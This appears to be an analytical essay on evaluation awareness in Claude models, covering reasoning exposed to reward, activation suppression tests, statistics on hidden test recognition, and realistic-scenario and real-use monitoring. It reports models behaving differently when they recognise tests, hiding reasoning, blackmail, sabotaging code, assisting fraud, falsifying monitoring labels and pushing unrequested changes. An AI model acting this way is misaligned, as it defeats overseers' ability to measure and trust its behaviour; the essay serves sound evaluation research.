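A developer can accidentally train a model not to mention tests in its written reasoning. Redwood Research's main criticism is about a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of its training episodes. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If the reward depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to leave out whatever lowers the reward, so a low count of remarks about tests is less reassuring. Redwood doesn't think these accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models write down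 less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on the reasoning being readable.

### Suppressing the suspicion

Testers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so. Anthropic compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one and found that patterns linked to fake or suspicious content had become much more active on honeypots. It then reran the tests while suppressing patterns like these, so that the model would treat the scenario as more real.

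When its suspicion of being tested was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often, mostly by going along with harmful instructions. But even in the worst case, it did no worse than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1 did without suppression. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over those models. That conclusion is reasonable, though the size of the effect varied with the scenario and the pattern suppressed.

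According to the forum post, the same technique made Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but hardly changed how often it misbehaved. The author guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well. That would fit the results of *Teaching Claude Why*, since Anthropic had replaced the honeypots with more varied training. But Anthropic suppressed the patterns at only one layer of the model, and the remarks never stopped completely, so the model may still have silently recognised some tests. A commenter adds that the technique could make a model less willing to mention a test without affecting its ability to recognise one.

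The problem has continued in newer models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party digest, says that Mythos Preview made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6 did in Anthropic's automated audit. Anthropic attributes the increase more to extra refusals and a change in how the model words them than to a large change in its reasoning about tests. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* notes that Anthropic also examined Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that it recognized tests without saying so.

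### How much recognition can hide

Suppose a model recognises a share a of test runs. If it misbehaves at rate h_R in the runs it recognises and at rate h_U in the others, the tester observes

h = a × h_R + (1 − a) × h_U

If the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, h_R is zero and

h_U = h / (1 − a)

An observed rate of 1% then corresponds to a true rate of 1.15% if the model recognises 13% of runs, but 10% if it recognises 90%. The correction is small if the model mentions every test it recognises, but could be very large if it recognises tests without mentioning them.

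A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when its measured failure rate is close to zero. Anthropic ran about 52,000 honeypot prompts on Sonnet 4.5, and the model acted deceptively twice. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of deception is about 0.012%. If the model recognised 99% of the runs as tests and always behaved well in those, both failures came from the other 520 runs, and the limit rises to about 1.2%. If it recognised every run, the result sets no limit on how often it deceives when it doesn't recognise a test. But the runs weren't independent, because many prompts were variations on a few core scenarios.

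Anthropic withheld the full results of the same kind of test for Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in similar real situations. In all three scenarios, the model's output had often mentioned being tested, and Anthropic assumed that the model recognised most of the remaining variations as tests without saying so.

A tester can instead leave out the runs in which the model mentions the test. This still keeps any runs in which the model recognised the test without saying so. It also changes the mix of scenarios, because models tend to comment on the most extreme ones, which may also be the most likely to elicit unsafe behaviour.

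Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic suggests that earlier models may have recognised some tests as fiction and played along. If Sonnet 4 took the blackmail scenario for a story, some of its 22% blackmail rate was role play, and part of the later improvement came from teaching the model to stay in character as Claude. But a model that blackmails someone because the situation resembles a story could do the same in a real situation.

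### Realistic scenarios and real use

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research the model is helping with, the type of activity, how much freedom the model has and whether it faces replacement, so a tester can see which of these affects the model's behaviour.

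This is a better standard than asking whether a scenario seems plausible to a person. But as with the checks on matched tests, a pass may only mean the tester used too few examples. If a model sorts 55 of 100 transcripts correctly, its true accuracy could be between about 45% and 65%. Testers also need to repeat the check for each new model, which may detect cues that earlier models missed. Souly still lists evaluation awareness as a limitation.

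New scenarios can also reveal problems that familiar tests no longer detect. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers. Case studies show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it is, so they can complement tests that measure its rate but can't replace them.

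Samples of real use avoid artificial scenarios. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had its staff use early versions for ordinary programming and had Sonnet 4 check about 10% of Sonnet 4.5's actions. The checks found occasional risky steps, such as pushing a change to an internal system without being asked, but no attempts to hide them and no increase over earlier models. For most of the traits it studied, Anthropic also saw no significant difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in pilot use.

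Such agreement is useful evidence against the idea that the model behaves well only in tests. But ordinary programming rarely gives a model a reason to blackmail anyone, so the sample provides little evidence of how the model would behave in the situations that the honeypots imitate. The monitor was also an older model from the same company, and might have missed subtler problems.

Both methods are likely to miss very rare actions. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw in about one of every million requests for code. A tester would have to examine about 3 million independent pieces of code for a 95% chance of including at least one with the flaw, and would then have to recognise it. A widely used model might produce that much code in normal use, but only the developer would have the records to search.
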